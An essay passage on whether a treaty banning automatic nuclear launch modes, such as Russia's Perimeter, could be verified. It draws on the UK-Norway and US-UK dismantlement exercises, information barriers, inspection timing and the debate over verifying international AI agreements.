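A treaty could require each government to declare in general terms how its launch system works, and to let the other side interview officers and engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among its methods for verifying rules on AI. Both methods are simple and have precedents. How well interviews work depends on whether people can lie undetected, while whistleblowing depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

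Perimeter shows that people may be the best source on launch control. But the insiders who described it spoke after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and their accounts conflicted. Whether insiders come forward can also depend on chance. According to Coe and Vaynman, the West discovered parts of Iraq's hidden weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected following a family dispute.

A government could defeat interviews by telling only a handful of engineers that a system can launch on its own. The officers in a command post might then honestly say that nothing launches without them. The engineers would risk a treason charge if they told a foreign inspector the truth.

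### Inspecting code and hardware

The most direct method would be to read the software. The code of a launch system with fixed rules might be simple enough that experts could read all of it and establish that no combination of sensor signals can start a launch without a key. This would be much harder for a system based on machine learning. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for explaining what a neural network does are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

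Inspectors could find nothing wrong with a weapon's code and still miss a function hidden in the chips that run it. Baker and colleagues list several problems that engineers would have to solve first, including how to compare a scanned chip with its declared design and how to build enclosures that reveal tampering. Inspectors would also have to know that every launch computer was running the program they had read.

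No government is likely to let inspectors read the code that controls its weapons, because an enemy who had read it could look for a signal that would block a launch or cause one. Inspectors would need a way to test the software without seeing it.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Scientists have worked on a similar problem with warheads. An inspector who watches a country dismantle a bomb wants to know that the bomb is real, but the country cannot reveal how it built the bomb. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began studying the problem together in 2007.

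The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes an exercise the two countries held in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles to avoid revealing real weapons information. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. Over several days, Torland took apart one mock bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

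The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches and read their notes before letting them leave the secure area. The inspectors sealed rooms and containers with tags covered in glitter and glue. They photographed the random glitter patterns so they would notice if someone replaced a seal.

They used an "information barrier" to identify the contents of a closed container. A detector measured the gamma rays from the container, and an electronic unit compared them with what the declared material should emit. The unit showed a green light for a match or a red light for no match, then erased the measurement. The two countries designed the device together, because the inspectors had to trust the light and the hosts had to trust that the device would reveal nothing else. The device worked, but the exercise omitted the important step of checking that the equipment supplied by the hosts was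 genuine.

The next exercise went less well, although Britain and Norway were NATO allies and both wanted it to succeed. In December 2010 Britain played the nuclear power at its real Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway sent the inspectors. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts had instructions to put security first and to react to requests instead of volunteering help. They gave the inspectors no building plans and would not explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not rule out a hidden route for removing material or judge how well the seals would work. The inspectors also worried that the hosts could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable plan for future inspections.

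The scientists then adapted the barrier to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material. They tested it at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. By 2015, after eight years of work, the barrier could confirm only whether plutonium in a laboratory was weapons-grade. The team was still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field.

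The United States and Britain also held an exercise in 2010 and 2011, this time between two nuclear powers. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe how the exercise's two fictional countries negotiated the measuring equipment and inspection procedure before monitoring a warhead's dismantlement.

An information barrier for launch software might be a jointly built computer that reads the code, checks whether any input could cause a launch without a human action, shows a green or red light, and erases its memory. Programmers can already check some small programs with fixed rules this exhaustively.

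But software, unlike plutonium, can change after the inspectors leave. The hosts could give the barrier an approved program and run a different one the next day. Seals would show whether someone had opened a computer's case, but the hosts could load a new program through a cable that the computer needs to operate. The barrier also depends on a threshold that both sides accept. They can agree on a ratio of isotopes, but nobody has defined a comparable number for human control. For a launch system with fixed rules, the barrier could keep the program secret during an inspection but could not stop the hosts from replacing it afterward.

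### How fast a country could cheat

New START's 18 inspections a year came to about one every 20 days. The table compares that interval with the time a country would need to build a silo, refit a bomber for a banned role, or load banned software. The times are illustrative assumptions.

| | New silo | Refitted bomber | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed time | 2 years | 30 days | 1 hour |
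| Average number of inspections in that time | 36 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| Yearly quota needed for an average of one inspection in that time | 0.5 | 12 | 8,760 |
| Owner could undo it within a day | no | no | yes |

These averages overstate the inspectors' chances, because they assume every inspection takes place at the right base. If a country refitted a fleet of 60 bombers five at a time, the work would take about a year, and inspectors would carry out 18 inspections before it was finished. But ten teams of technicians could load new software into all 60 in six hours.

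A larger inspection quota would not help much, because the hosts need some notice to receive foreign inspectors at a nuclear base. With a day's notice, they could restore the permitted software, which would take about an hour, but they could not fill in a silo or rewire a bomber. Only permanent monitoring of each computer would close this gap, and a nuclear power would be unlikely to accept a foreign device inside its launch bunkers.

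Loading an existing program takes one hour, but writing and testing one could take years and leave traces, as the construction and procurement at Kosvinsky Kamen did. A ban on developing and testing an automatic mode would therefore give the other side more warning than a promise to keep an existing mode switched off.

Inspections might also stop in a crisis, when a leader would be most likely to turn on an automatic launch mode. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that START I let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because neither was willing to limit its freedom to protect its weapons.

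### Optimists and sceptics

Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying agreements on AI. He found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements. The INF Treaty, START I and New START together led to only one accusation of a serious secret violation, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. He tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate in that case.

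Baker also notes that few countries have tried to cheat on the strong verification systems, so these remain largely untested. Weaker ones have failed. Iraq, for example, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to the ones international inspectors were visiting. The strong systems all grew out of weaker ones, as governments gained experience and reacted to failures. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later.

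Baker's later work with Kulp and others describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. In principle, each could detect a violation by itself. But they say that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies, and that until they do, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods.

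Both studies cover AI that needs thousands of specialized chips. These chips fill large data centres that other countries have a chance of finding and counting, somewhat as they do with missile silos. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly uses limits on computing power as a proxy, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what an ideal agreement should require.

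A launch system does not need a data centre. Perimeter ran on 1980s electronics, and a torpedo's navigation software has to fit inside the torpedo. The optimists may be right that AI development can be verified, but their methods may still offer little to a treaty on nuclear launch beyond the interviews, whistleblowers and spies it would rely on anyway.

Fujimoto and Benz think the obstacle is that inspectors would have nothing to measure. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and AI has no equivalent that could detect harmful behaviour before it happens. This objection seems decisive for launch software but is weaker for vehicles, since inspectors can see that a bomber has no cockpit, and satellites can see the submarines that carry Poseidon.

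The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, objects that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, because the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it and eventually withdrew. But in that case the United States had evidence of a missile flight. With software, the evidence might be one engineer's word, which a reluctant government could ignore much more easily.

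### Whether an unverifiable rule is worth having

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans without verification, such as those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. These examples are encouraging, but armies can do without such weapons fairly easily. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

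An unverified rule can work when a state would want to follow it without a treaty. In strategic arms control, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads but had no verification system. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I's inspections ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because a larger arsenal would cost too much to maintain.

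A rule on automatic launch would be least reliable where the danger is greatest, because the governments most tempted to automate are the ones that fear a first strike. It would also be easier to enforce in a country with a free press and public budgets. Coe and Vaynman make the general point that open societies are easier to monitor from outside.

Still, a country would lose very little by keeping its promise, even if the other side cheated. If Russia secretly kept an automatic launch mode, the United States would face a greater risk of accidental war, but automating its own missiles would only increase that risk. A secret breach of a warhead limit is different, because the United States might need more warheads to respond. The United States could therefore sign a rule on launch that it couldn't verify, but it would be much harder to justify signing an unverifiable limit on warheads.

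If American planners believed Russia's promise that no machine could order retaliation, they might be more tempted in a crisis to attack Russia's leadership. That would be dangerous if the promise were false, so they would have to keep planning as if Perimeter could launch by itself, whatever Russia had signed.

A treaty could also change how people inside each country behave. Gubrud and Altmann want governments to make violations a crime and to oblige soldiers and citizens to report them. Few Russian officers would risk reporting one today. But information does come out, and the retired general Victor Khalin, for example, wrote that Perimeter can work in automatic mode. Russia had never promised to keep a person in the launch decision, so he was not describing a violation. If it had made that promise, other governments could have demanded an explanation.
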